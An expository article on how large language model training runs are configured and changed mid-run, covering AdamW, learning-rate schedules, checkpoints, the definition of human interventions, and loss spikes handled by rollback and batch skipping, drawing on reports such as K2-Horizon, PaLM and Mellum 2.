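# Mid-run changes to large training runs, and whether the finished model was planned

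## What a training run fixes in advance and what can still be changed

A large language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random. A training run is the continuous process that turns this untrained network into a model through repeated small updates to the weights, each based on a fresh batch of text. Large runs use thousands of processors (GPUs) for weeks or months.

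Engineers prepare a large training run in detail, then often change it partway through. They may return to an earlier saved state after a loss spike (a sudden jump in prediction error), lower the learning rate, alter part of the network or feed it different text. The effect of these changes depends on how a run works and which parts of it engineers fixed before launch.

### One training step

A run repeats the same five operations, usually hundreds of thousands of times.

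1. The program draws a batch, a set number of token sequences from the training text.
2. The network predicts each token in the batch from the tokens before it, and the program computes the loss, the number that training tries to lower. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next.
3. The program computes the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly.
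4. The optimizer, a fixed rule, converts the gradient into a step for each weight.
5. The program applies the steps, and the next batch follows.

The largest model in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), an account of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens and a loss of 0.88. At that loss, the model gives the right token a probability of about 41% (as a geometric mean). A network that spread its probability evenly over the same vocabulary would have a loss of 12.4.

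In its simplest form the update rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · gₜ

where θ stands for all the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate. The learning rate scales the step: double it, and every weight moves twice as far on the same evidence. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by a company that trains and hosts open models, shows what is at stake. Its engineers trained the same one-billion-weight model at four learning rates. At 0.05 the loss shot up almost at once and never recovered. At 0.0001 the model learned steadily but much more slowly than at the two rates in between, 0.0005 and 0.005, which did about equally well.

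Most large runs use a more elaborate rule called AdamW. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v):

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
θ ← θ − η · ( m / (√v + ε) + λθ )

The formula omits a small correction for the averages starting at zero. Dividing by √v gives each weight a step size suited to its own gradients, ε prevents division by zero, and λ (weight decay) pulls weights gently towards zero. With the common values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, m averages over roughly the last ten steps and v over roughly the last twenty. m and v form the optimizer state, which matters whenever a run stops and resumes.

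### The schedule and the batch

The learning rate normally follows a schedule. It rises from near zero during a warm-up, often of about 2,000 steps, because large updates are risky while the weights are still random. Later it falls so that the weights can settle. Traditionally, it falls along a cosine curve that starts at the end of the warm-up and finishes at the end of the run. The team must therefore know the length of the run at launch. If it later decides to train longer, it has to start over to follow the proper curve.

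The warmup–stable–decay schedule avoids this commitment. It holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only over the last 10–20% of the tokens. When Hugging Face compared it with a cosine schedule, cosine was ahead through the middle of the run, but warmup–stable–decay caught up during its decay. For five of its six models, the K2 Team skipped the decay, holding the rate at its peak to the end of pre-training and averaging the weights of the last few checkpoints instead. Schedules of this kind let developers decide the length of the run during training rather than before launch.

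A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which permits a higher learning rate. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the learning rate by √k when the batch grows k-fold. Beyond a certain batch size, adding more text per step helps little, and the model needs more tokens in total to reach the same loss. That limit rises as training proceeds, so some teams enlarge the batch partway through. The Chinese company DeepSeek had raised the batch size for its V3 model from 12.6 million to 62.9 million tokens by the time it had trained on 469 billion tokens. A change in a setting during a run therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone departed from a plan.

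### Before launch

Most of the choices are set in a configuration file. Hugging Face's file for its small test model lists three datasets with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the shape of the network, the optimizer's constants, 2,000 warm-up steps, 18,000 decay steps and the batch size. A large run has similar entries. The table uses the first phase of the largest K2-Horizon model as an example.

| Setting | What it determines | Largest K2-Horizon model, phase 1 |
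|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The number, shape and arrangement of the weights | 61 layers; 379 billion weights, of which about 24 billion act on any one token |
| Optimizer | How gradients become steps | AdamW, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95, weight decay 0.073 |
| Learning-rate schedule | The size of the steps over time | 4,500 steps of warm-up to 0.00014, then constant |
| Batch size | How much text informs each step | 33.6 million tokens |
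| Data mixture and order | Which text the model sees, and when | Web text, code, mathematics, scientific and multilingual text |
| Length | When training stops | 210,000 steps, 7.05 trillion tokens |

Random seeds, also fixed in advance, determine the initial weights and how the data is shuffled. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, Foreman (2026) told an audience at Argonne National Laboratory that the same seed, data files and weights in principle produce the same batch on every processor in every run. In practice, the batches also depend on the software. Foreman's team merged outside changes into its training code 46 times in seven weeks, and any of them could have shifted the random numbers. So after each merge, the team ran 50 test steps and checked that loss, gradient size and memory use matched a reference exactly.

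Some of these settings are harder to change after launch than others. The hardest are the architecture and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The saved weights of a 61-layer network do not fit a network of another shape unless engineers modify them, and a new tokenizer would change the meaning of every token number. The random initial weights cannot be changed once the first training step has overwritten them. But engineers can change the learning rate, the batch size, the optimizer's constants and the remaining data and continue from the same weights, because the training program reads these as it runs or whenever it resumes. Such changes affect only later training. To redo earlier training, engineers need to restart from an older copy of the weights.

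Teams compile published tables of settings after a run, so the tables record what the run did. The step counts in the K2 Team's table, for example, are the points at which training actually ended. Only a document from the day of launch can establish what the team intended at that time.

### Evidence from smaller models

Teams can't run a trillion-token training run several times and keep the best result, so they test choices in ablations, small training experiments that each change only one thing. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights. Ablations and debugging together used 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

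An improvement in a small model often shrinks in a large one. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a "scaling ladder" for detecting this. The company trains a series of models of increasing size, from 12 layers upwards, once with the proposed change and once without, keeping the number of tokens per active weight the same. It then fits a curve of loss against computing to the baseline series and uses it to estimate how much more computing the baseline would need to match the changed model. If the advantage persists as the models get larger, the company adds the change to the next baseline. The final model has 78 layers and about a trillion weights.

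The K2 Team's choice of batch size shows the limits of such evidence. The team first planned to use batches of 67 million tokens for its largest model. It tested scaled-down versions of that batch on networks between an eighth and a twelfth as wide, and halving the batch lowered the final training loss by 2.7%, 5.1% and 3.4%. On text held back from training, halving lowered the loss by 1.1% and 0.4% at two of the widths and raised it by 0.1% at the third. The team decided to halve the batch. The experiments favour that reasoned choice but leave considerable uncertainty about its effect at full size.

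Small experiments narrow the choices at launch but don't guarantee that the full run will go as expected. Hugging Face found two newer optimizers that beat AdamW on a one-billion-weight model but diverged more often at three billion, possibly because of a software bug. Its engineers trust negative results from small models but are cautious about positive ones. When Foreman's team tested a range of learning rates on a model with 80 billion weights, three of the optimizers failed within the first 14 steps. He attributes this to the limited precision of the arithmetic at that width rather than to tuning.

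### Checkpoints

Because hardware fails constantly at this scale, the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run from which training can resume. Foreman lists its contents: the weights in full precision, the optimizer state, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step number, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. The optimizer state holds two numbers for each weight, so it takes about twice as much space as the weights. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint for a model with 20 billion weights should take about 240 gigabytes, and Foreman measured 232.

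Saving copies of the model too often slows training, but if they are too far apart, a crash destroys hours of work. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps, or about 8 billion tokens for its largest model. It later deleted most of the older copies, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. The longer ago a problem began, therefore, the fewer copies a team may have from around that point to restart from.

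A run resumed from a full checkpoint can continue almost exactly as before. If only the weights were saved, the model still predicts text just as well, but AdamW has lost its two running averages, m and v. At the first step, m and √v both derive from a single gradient, so their ratio is about +1 or −1 for nearly every weight. Each weight then moves by the full learning rate in a direction set by one batch. Normally, gradients that disagree from batch to batch partly cancel in m, which makes the steps smaller. Teams that discard the optimizer state therefore warm the learning rate up again while the averages rebuild.

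The K2 Team restarted without the optimizer state between the two phases of its largest run, using a new warm-up of 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the first phase and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second. The data mixture changed at the same time, so the increase does not isolate the effect of losing the optimizer state.

### The stages of training

Pre-training is the longest stage, in which the model gains most of its knowledge by predicting the next token in a very large and broad body of text. Mid-training continues with the same objective on a smaller, more carefully selected set of text, often with a falling learning rate and longer passages. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools, through example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

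The share of training data used in each stage varies between models. Microsoft AI used 30 trillion tokens for pre-training and 3.55 trillion for mid-training. For the 32-billion-weight model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI used about 5.5 trillion tokens for pre-training. It then did two parallel mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens each, merged their weights, and trained the merged model on 100 billion tokens of longer documents. The breaks between stages are natural points to examine the model and reconsider the rest of the plan.

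### The price of starting again

When something goes wrong, the cleanest remedy would be to correct the settings and begin from step one. Cost is the obvious reason why teams seldom do so late in a run. About 56 days passed between the start of training for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model and the evaluation of its finished reasoning version, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that makes

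56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 GPUs × $2 ≈ $2.75 million.

The figure includes time lost to crashes and all three stages of training. It leaves out salaries and the work of developing the recipe, which was done on models with seven billion weights or fewer.

Pre-training occupied half the cluster for 9.5 days and all of it for another 35. If an engineer discovered a fault on day 40, going back one day would discard about $49,000 of computing, while starting over would discard about $1.7 million and forty days of training. Microsoft AI pre-trained its model on about 8,000 GPUs of a newer type, where one day would cost nearly $400,000 even at the same hourly price per GPU.

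A company with a large research budget could pay for a second attempt at a final training run, because the final run is often a small part of what it spends. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. They put the share at 22.6% for the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% for its competitor Z.ai.

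Lost time is harder to make up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, so a competitor who starts three months later needs roughly a quarter less computing for the same model. A team that restarts after three months gives competitors that advantage and also delays the next project that needs its cluster.

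Whether to restart a run depends partly on how early the problem is found. Hugging Face did restart SmolLM3, after one trillion of its planned 11 trillion tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes several false starts at Arcee AI, an American company, in training a model with 400 billion weights. Three targeted remedies each helped only for a while. The engineers were short of time, so they then applied six changes together without testing them separately. Training became stable, but they could not tell which of the six was responsible.

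Not every change is made to fix a fault. Later in the same run, Arcee's engineers developed a better way of mixing long documents into batches, and they added it before the last phase of pre-training instead of saving it for their next model. During a long run, engineers can learn things they did not know at launch and still use them in that run.

A finished model depends on a configuration file, small experiments and, in many cases, choices that nobody had written down when training began. Is it the product of a specified procedure, or of decisions people made along the way?

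## What counts as an intervention and what is routine operation

Large training runs stop and resume often, and most interruptions involve no decision about the model. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted about 55,000 incidents in the Chinese company's language-model training jobs over three months. Most were crashes, hangs and storage or network errors. In 17.3%, people stopped a run on purpose to adjust its code or data. To judge how much people steered a model after training began, one has to separate these deliberate stops from the other incidents.

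### A definition

In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team treats automatic restarts after hardware faults and failed jobs as routine operation, and reserves the word "interventions" for "deliberate human changes to a run's configuration, data, or code". *K2-V2* (2025), the same team's account of a model with 70 billion weights, had used the word a year earlier for automatic returns to a checkpoint as well.

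The narrower definition excludes accidents, because they are not deliberate, and anything a program does under a fixed rule, because no person decides on it at the time. It also excludes many things that people do by hand. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a pre-training run on 504 GPUs, covers 21 recoveries from interruptions. Automatic retries handled four, with a median downtime of 1.9 hours, and operators handled the other 17, with a median of 3.3 hours. An operator who relaunches a crashed run from its latest checkpoint does the same job as the retry program, though more slowly at night and at weekends. This is routine operation because the run continues as before.

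Taken literally, the K2 Team's wording has a gap. An engineer who sends a run back several thousand steps may leave the settings, the data and the code exactly as they were, yet has plainly intervened. The definition works better with two additions. An intervention is a deliberate human change to a run's configuration, data or code after launch, where the configuration includes:

- the choice of an earlier checkpoint than the latest one to resume from;
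- the rules of any program that can stop, resume or alter the run.

The words "after launch" refer to the decision, so a scheduled drop in the learning rate doesn't count.

### The K2-Horizon loss monitor

The K2 Team's loss monitor, which runs alongside the training of the largest K2-Horizon model, shows how much a program can do without an intervention.

1. Every 30 minutes, it reads the loss at each step of the last 35 minutes. The overlap helps to catch a spike that falls across two readings.
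2. It looks for 10 consecutive steps in which every loss is above 0.97 and the largest is above 1.2.
3. If it finds such a window, it selects the last checkpoint on the 250-step grid at or before the first flagged step.
4. It relaunches the run from that checkpoint.

A second, looser test looks for five steps above 0.95 with a maximum above 0.99. It only sends a notification.

The loss was about 0.88 towards the end of the first phase of training. Step 2 combines two conditions because each would raise false alarms alone. A single noisy step can exceed 1.2, and the loss can sit slightly above its usual level for a while without getting worse. In one example from the first phase, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for one step, and training continued unaffected. In another, it began to climb at step 84,114, reached 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. For a flag at step t, the monitor resumes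 from

⌊t / 250⌋ × 250

which gives step 84,000 in this case. The run in fact resumed at step 82,001. The rule alone would not have chosen a point so far back, so an engineer probably did.

The thresholds are absolute values of the loss, so people have to retune them whenever its normal range shifts. The range shifted at the start of the second phase, and the loss was still 0.98 at the end of that phase. With the old thresholds, ordinary training would have met the first condition much of the time, and one noisy step above 1.2 could have rolled the run back.

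The monitor can also resume from the same checkpoint any number of times. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times. The K2 Team deliberately set no limit, so that repeated failures would draw an engineer's attention to the checkpoint and the engineer would make the difficult decision about how far to go back. This approach can be slow. If the monitor triggered all of those resumes, they took about 20 hours, because it takes a reading every half-hour.

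*Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), which describes a reproduction of the small model GPT-2, gives a program more authority in one respect, because its monitor can permanently end a run. The monitor does this if the loss on held-out text is more than 5% above that of a reference run at the same step in three consecutive evaluations. Past the reference run's last measurement, the developer had to estimate the threshold. Comparisons there can only raise an alert, because a wrong estimate could needlessly end a run of several days. Relative thresholds like this need no retuning as the loss falls, but they require a comparable earlier run, which a team training its largest model yet does not have.

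### Rules that people change and code that programs change

If an engineer retunes the K2-Horizon monitor midway through a run, the retuning is an intervention, because a person has changed which spikes trigger a return to a checkpoint. The later returns are still routine, because they happen automatically. One such decision can affect dozens of returns, so the number of returns is a poor guide to the number of human decisions.

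A code change can also be routine operation. When a restart doesn't fix a failure, ByteDance's system automatically removes recently added features, on the assumption that a recent update is to blame, and starts the run again. Wan and colleagues report that this resolved 12 of 175 incidents in a three-month run and 14 of 125 in a one-month run. Nobody decides on these removals individually, so they are not interventions, although the updates they undo were.

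At ByteDance, a single restart can also be both an intervention and routine operation. Engineers stop the run immediately for urgent fixes. Less urgent changes wait for the next failure, by default for up to 24 hours, and the system applies them during recovery. In the run's history this looks like an ordinary crash and restart, although the run continues with different code.

AI agents make the human role in a change harder to identify. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how the developers SII and Xinxu AI used agents while training a model with 30 billion weights. In two pilot runs, the agents detected odd outputs, such as a string resembling a secret access key. They searched 1,053 subsets of the training data for the source and proposed repairs. People chose what to investigate first and approved or rejected each repair. An approved repair would be an intervention if applied to a run in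 progress, because a person decided on it, whether or not that person had studied the evidence.

### A change of hardware

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, moved its Mellum 2 model from 32 machines to 16 about halfway through pre-training. It kept the batch size the same, so the move should have affected only training speed, but one part of the loss fell noticeably.

Mellum 2 has 64 "experts" in each layer, sub-networks of which only eight process any one token. Training adds a small load-balancing term to the loss, which penalises uneven use of the experts. The *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to the way the software computes this term. Each GPU processes its share of a batch in small portions. For each portion, the software estimates how evenly the experts are used from a running average over the portions so far in that step.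 With the published settings, each of the 256 GPUs processed 8 portions per step before the move, and each of the 128 GPUs processed 16 afterwards. Averaging over more portions brings the estimate closer to the true distribution, so the computed penalty is lower.

Kojic and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour did not change and that the effect on quality was immaterial. This is plausible, since the term has a weight of only 0.001. But the term contributes to the gradient, so the updates after the move differed slightly from those that 32 machines would have produced. Measuring the difference would require a second run left on the larger cluster. The move counts as an intervention because people deliberately changed the configuration, even though they meant to change only the hardware.

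Changing the hardware usually affects a training run unless engineers design for it. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *OPEN-1B*. First, computers round the result of each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order in which processors add the numbers. Second, most data-loading programs put the text in a different order when the number of GPUs changes. SII and Xinxu AI had the second problem when they resumed a run with the same batch size but a different division of the work, and had to repair the program to restore the order of the text. For their own small model, Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum and defined the training text as one numbered sequence that is the same on any number of GPUs.

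### Accidents and faults left in place

An accidental change is not an intervention, however much it affects the model, because it is not deliberate. This applies when someone switches off a setting by mistake, as engineers did with a filter while training the open model Marin 32B. Switching the setting back on after the team finds the error is an intervention.

A run can also depart from its plan without any change after launch. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a case in which the configuration file named an optimizer called AdaMuon, but the training program never read that entry and built a different optimizer. The loss fell as usual, so the developer discovered the error only in an audit partway through the project. Neither the configuration file nor an accurate list of interventions would have shown which optimizer the run used.

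In the Mellum 2 run, by contrast, the team knew about a fault and left it in place. JetBrains had cut long documents into pieces of 8,192 tokens, and some of the pieces were exact duplicates. Its software then sorted the pieces by a hash, a number computed from their content, which put identical pieces side by side at about the same position in each of the 16 parts of a training phase. The loss dipped briefly each time the run reached them, 16 times per phase. The team judged the dips to be small and isolated and saw no effect on the rest of training. Removing the duplicates from the already prepared data would have been difficult, so the team carried on.

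The team changed nothing, so this was not an intervention, but it was a decision about what the model would learn from. When two loss spikes occurred at the very beginning of training, the same team had traced them to sequences with very little variety, such as one repeated token, and filtered out every sequence with fewer than 82 different tokens. Both problems came from repetitive text, and in both cases people looked at the evidence and chose a response, but a list of interventions would include only the filter.

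### Three separate questions

The word "intervention" runs together three questions that have independent answers.

**Was the change human or automatic?** A change counts as human if a person decided to make that particular change, and as automatic if a program made it by applying a rule. People also wrote the rule, but they didn't know when it would apply.

The clearest evidence of whether a change was foreseen is the run plan, which is what the team wrote down before launch, including the settings, the data, the schedule and any rules for changing them. A contingency rule in the plan specifies which change follows which observation. A change can also be partly foreseen. The K2 Team knew that its thresholds would need retuning if the loss shifted, but it may not have known the new values.

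One way to classify a change is by whether it alters what the model learns. A change is neutral if the run would have made the same updates without it, apart from rounding, and consequential otherwise. After a change that should only make training faster, ByteDance's engineers sometimes test this by going back a few steps and checking that the loss repeats bit for bit.

Automatic changes can be designed to affect training significantly. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a program used in training the Ling models that skips the update when it detects a loss spike and randomly mixes the affected data into later batches. If the spike persists, the program also lowers the learning rate. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) reports a milder effect in a group of models trained with a rule that skips steps with abnormally large gradients. The rule rarely applied, but when it did, it applied to different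 data in different models, so they did not all learn from exactly the same text even though the team had followed its plan.

Automatic changes can also have significant effects by accident. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested software that Amazon uses to train released models further, and found five faults that made a resumed run differ from its checkpoint without any error message. In one case, the optimizer's step count was wrong after the run resumed. The loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. AdamW uses the step count to correct its running averages, which start at zero. With the common constants, wrongly restarting the count makes the next step about 10/√20 ≈ 2.2 times too large.

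| Event | Who decided | Foreseen? | Alters what the model learns? | Intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic restart with everything restored | Program | Yes | No, apart from rounding | No |
| Automatic restart that loses the step count | Program | No | Yes | No |
| Ling's rule for loss spikes | Program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Faster code that reproduces the loss exactly | Person | In general terms | No | Yes |
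| Retuning the K2-Horizon monitor | Person | In general terms | Only through later returns to a checkpoint | Yes |
| Mellum 2's move to 16 machines | Person | Unclear | Slightly | Yes |
| Mellum 2's filter for repetitive text | Person | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping Mellum 2's duplicates | Person | No | No, but the duplicates may | No |

Published statistics seldom follow these divisions. ByteDance's category of deliberate stops includes switches to faster code, which should not change the model, as well as skipped data and new learning rates, which do change it. The K2 Team classifies each resume by how far back the run went, regardless of what triggered it, so the 40 rollbacks it reports for its largest model are not a count of human decisions.

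## Returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping data

Of the 40 rollbacks in the largest K2-Horizon run, 35 followed a loss spike. Some spikes fade within a few steps. Others persist, and the run may never get back to its former loss. According to Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, the most widely adopted remedy is to go back to an earlier checkpoint and leave out the data around the spike:

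1. Engineers stop the run and choose a checkpoint from before the spike.
2. The program reloads that checkpoint.
3. The run either replays the same batches or jumps ahead in the data, which is known as batch skipping.
4. If the loss stays normal, training continues from there.

When a run returns to an earlier checkpoint, the steps it had taken since that checkpoint become an erased branch. The remaining segments, joined end to end, form the accepted trajectory, which leads to the final model.

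### Telling a spike from noise

The loss is always noisy, and both its usual level and the size of the noise change during training. The K2 Team therefore compares each loss with the run's own recent past. It introduced a robust z-score for this purpose in *K2-V2* and used it again in *K2-Horizon*:

MADₜ = median of |yₛ − mₛ| over all steps s in W(t)

zₜ = (yₜ − mₜ) / (1.4826 · MADₜ)

Here yₜ is the loss at step t, and W(t) is a window of recent steps covering 1% of the run, which is 12,500 steps for K2-V2. The median loss in that window is mₜ, and MADₜ is the median distance from mₜ. Because both are medians, a few spikes barely change them. The factor 1.4826 converts the MAD to a standard deviation if the noise is normally distributed.

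A spike episode begins when z rises above 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. If the noise were normally distributed, z would exceed 5 about once in 3.5 million steps, so chance alone should almost never cause an episode in a phase of 210,000 steps.

The one-step jump in loss from 0.89 to 1.07 in the largest K2-Horizon run had a z of about 15. One unit of z was therefore about 0.012, and any loss above roughly 0.95 would have counted as a spike. The run's automatic monitor ignored many such spikes because they were too short.

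### Why the loss jumps

AdamW divides each step by √v, where v is its running average of squared gradients. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, trace spikes to a lag in this average. They demonstrate it on a problem with one weight and no data at all, minimising ½θ²:

1. As θ approaches zero, the gradient shrinks and v shrinks with it, so the effective learning rate η/√v grows.
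2. Above a threshold, every step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Theory puts the threshold at 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), which is 38 for β₁ = 0.9. In the experiments the loss began to spike at about that value, whatever the learning rate.
3. The gradient now grows, but v still reflects the small gradients of the past. The steps stay too large and the loss shoots up.
4. Once the large gradients dominate v, the steps shrink and the loss comes down again.

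Ordinary gradient descent converges smoothly on the same problem at these learning rates. The curvature is also the same everywhere, so this case can't be explained by the weights moving into a more steeply curved region.

Since v averages over roughly 1/(1 − β₂) steps, a smaller β₂ shortens the lag, and Bai and colleagues found that lowering it reduced spikes. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a similar remedy for models of molecules, whose loss did not recover from spikes by itself. Lowering β₂ and moving the normalisation layers together prevented the spikes, so the effect of each change is unclear. The lag is unlikely to explain all spikes in language models, because K2-Horizon still had hundreds of them with a β₂ of 0.95, which averages over only about 20 steps.

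In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) propose that a spike requires both an unusual batch and a vulnerable model. They studied four models at Meta, the largest with 546 billion weights. In the early layers of large models, gradients can fall far below ε, the small constant in AdamW's formula. The steps then become tiny, and the weights in those layers barely change. Because the batches are also large, successive gradients are nearly identical and no longer cancel in the running average m. From then on, only ε keeps the steps small.

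A rare batch that produces a much larger gradient removes this restraint. Suppose that the gradient for a weight has been steady at 10⁻¹⁰ and that ε is 10⁻⁸. Each step is then about 1% of the learning rate. If one batch brings a gradient of 10⁻⁶, m rises to about 10⁻⁷ and √v to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, and the step becomes

10⁻⁷ / (2.2 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.43

times the learning rate, 43 times larger than before. If a whole layer moves this way at once, the next gradient is larger still, and a chain reaction follows. It ends when the gradients vary so widely that they cancel again.

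In the spikes that Molybog and colleagues examined, the early layers' gradients grew one step before the loss did. Layers with the pattern of updates linked to these spikes appeared in the larger models but not in those with 7 and 30 billion weights, which had no such spikes. Their theory doesn't explain why the loss sometimes fails to recover.

If the first explanation is right, a spike can develop without unusual data, so skipping a batch should do little to prevent later spikes. If the second is right, skipping the batch removes the trigger, and training is safe from spikes until another rare batch comes up.

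Either kind of trouble may be possible without Adam. Molybog and colleagues suspected Adam because every large run they knew of had used some form of it, and they called for tests with other optimizers. DeepSeek has since trained models with up to 1.6 trillion weights mainly with Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still reports notable instability, and links the spikes to extreme values in the layers that divide the work among experts. This isn't a full test of training without Adam, because DeepSeek kept AdamW for the first layer, which converts tokens into numbers and is one of the layers where Molybog and colleagues saw the problem.

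### PaLM and the question of bad data

Google used batch skipping in 2022 while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. Molybog and colleagues recount that the loss spiked dozens of times. After a spike, Google's engineers resumed from a checkpoint about 100 steps before it and skipped about 200 to 500 batches, which covered the data seen just before and during the spike, and the spike did not return. If a spike began at step 50,000, the run would resume at step 49,900 with a batch originally due between steps 50,100 and 50,400.

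To test whether the skipped text was the cause, Google then fed the same batches to the model in a different state, and no spike occurred. The batches were therefore not enough to cause a spike by themselves, although they may still have been necessary. The test also doesn't show whether the skipping was needed. Testing that would require going back the same 100 steps and replaying the original data.

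Later runs support the first conclusion. The K2-Horizon models with 3.7 and 36 billion weights were trained on identical batches at every step, with the same peak learning rate. But the smaller one had 226 spike episodes, including those on erased branches, and the larger one had 33. If certain batches caused spikes regardless of the model, the counts should have been closer. The chemistry models also had spikes under several random orders of the data. Bad data can still be the main cause, as with the two early spikes that the *Mellum2 Technical Report* traces to repetitive text.

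### Does skipping only delay the next spike?

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, tested batch skipping. They raised the learning rate of a model with 162 million weights until it produced fast spikes, in which the loss shoots up and then recovers. Their program skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000 steps. It also restored the optimizer state from one or two steps earlier, but more spikes soon followed.

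Chen and colleagues examined one spike closely and found that it depended heavily on the exact text. In the worst prediction, the model had to complete "Commandery" after "Command" but gave an extreme score to an unrelated token, for a loss of 610. When they replaced the last token of the context with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7. In a separate run, ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the major spikes but made the model learn less well overall. The harmful combinations of words followed no pattern that a filter could use.

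Chen and colleagues conclude that individual batches set off fast spikes but that the underlying weakness lies in the weights and the optimizer state. This does not contradict the experience with PaLM, because the two procedures differ in several ways:

| | PaLM | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 540 billion weights | 162 million weights |
| Cause of instability | Arose during normal training | Deliberately high learning rate |
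| Distance back | About 100 steps | One or two steps |
| Data skipped | About 200–500 batches | Each batch that exceeded the limit |
| Result | That spike did not return | Further spikes soon followed |

Going back one or two steps leaves the model almost unchanged, so a persistent weakness would remain. The small model's learning rate peaked at about 0.15, roughly a thousand times the rate in the largest K2-Horizon run. Its normalisation layers also lacked the adjustable scaling factors that many modern models have, and adding them largely removed the fast spikes. The experiment shows that a weakness can outlast the batch that exposes it, but not that PaLM's longer jump back would fail in a large model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to natural spikes at that scale.

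Skipping data did not stop new loss spikes from appearing elsewhere in PaLM's training. *DeepSeek-V4* states that simple rollbacks restored training only temporarily, because the spikes came back. DeepSeek then had to change the training method.

Even a fairly deep rollback may be useless for one kind of failure. Chen and colleagues also studied slow divergences that appear only after long training and never recover. The scores that the last layer assigns to tokens drift upwards for a long time before the loss rises. The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but large numbers leave less precision for the differences between scores, and rounding errors eventually overwhelm training. In models with 28 million weights, computing the last layer at higher precision prevented the failure in all five runs. A checkpoint saved shortly before the loss rises already contains most of the drift,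 so a run resumed from it should fail again unless something else changes.

A rollback does have one advantage over leaving out a batch after the model has already learned from it. The spike also affects the optimizer state. Huang and colleagues found gradients up to 1,000 times their usual size in small models. Such a gradient enters v as its square, a million times the normal value. With β₂ = 0.95, its contribution after k steps is

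0.05 × 0.95ᵏ × 1,000,000

times a normal squared gradient, and it takes about 210 steps to fall to 1. Until then, the weights concerned move too little. Clipping, which scales down large gradients before they reach the optimizer, reduces this effect. Restoring an earlier optimizer state removes it completely.

### Narrow and wide spikes

Every return to a checkpoint wastes some computation, so a team has to decide which loss spikes justify one. For K2-V2, the K2 Team rolled back only after wide spikes. It trained through narrow ones because the loss often recovers from those on its own.

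Like the later K2-Horizon monitor, its program used one threshold for how long the loss stayed high and another for how high it went. This caution meant the program could not react until the loss had been high for a whole window of steps.

The K2 Team says it adopted the rule because it had seen wide spikes sometimes harm performance on later tasks. It does not report a comparison between wide spikes it left alone and wide spikes it erased. The evidence that narrow spikes are harmless is mixed. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes the further training of language models on biological data, reports essentially the same loss on held-out data for checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, improved a model with 60 million weights by setting its abnormally large gradients to zero, even though the loss showed only small bumps. The two findings are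 compatible, because a model can recover fully from one spike and still be slightly worse off after many.

### The largest K2-Horizon run

After a spike in K2-Horizon's training, the K2 Team normally resumed from the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back. The team uses "rollback" only for going back further than that. The table shows how much its six models differed.

| Model (weights) | Spike episodes kept | Spike episodes erased | Erased share | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
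|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 65 | 2 | 3% | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 225 | 1 | 0.4% | 1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 403 | 106 | 21% | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 100 | 5 | 5% | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion | 30 | 3 | 9% | 5 | 2,072 |
| Largest, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 69% | 29 | 4,217 |
| Largest, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 35% | 11 | 3,761 |

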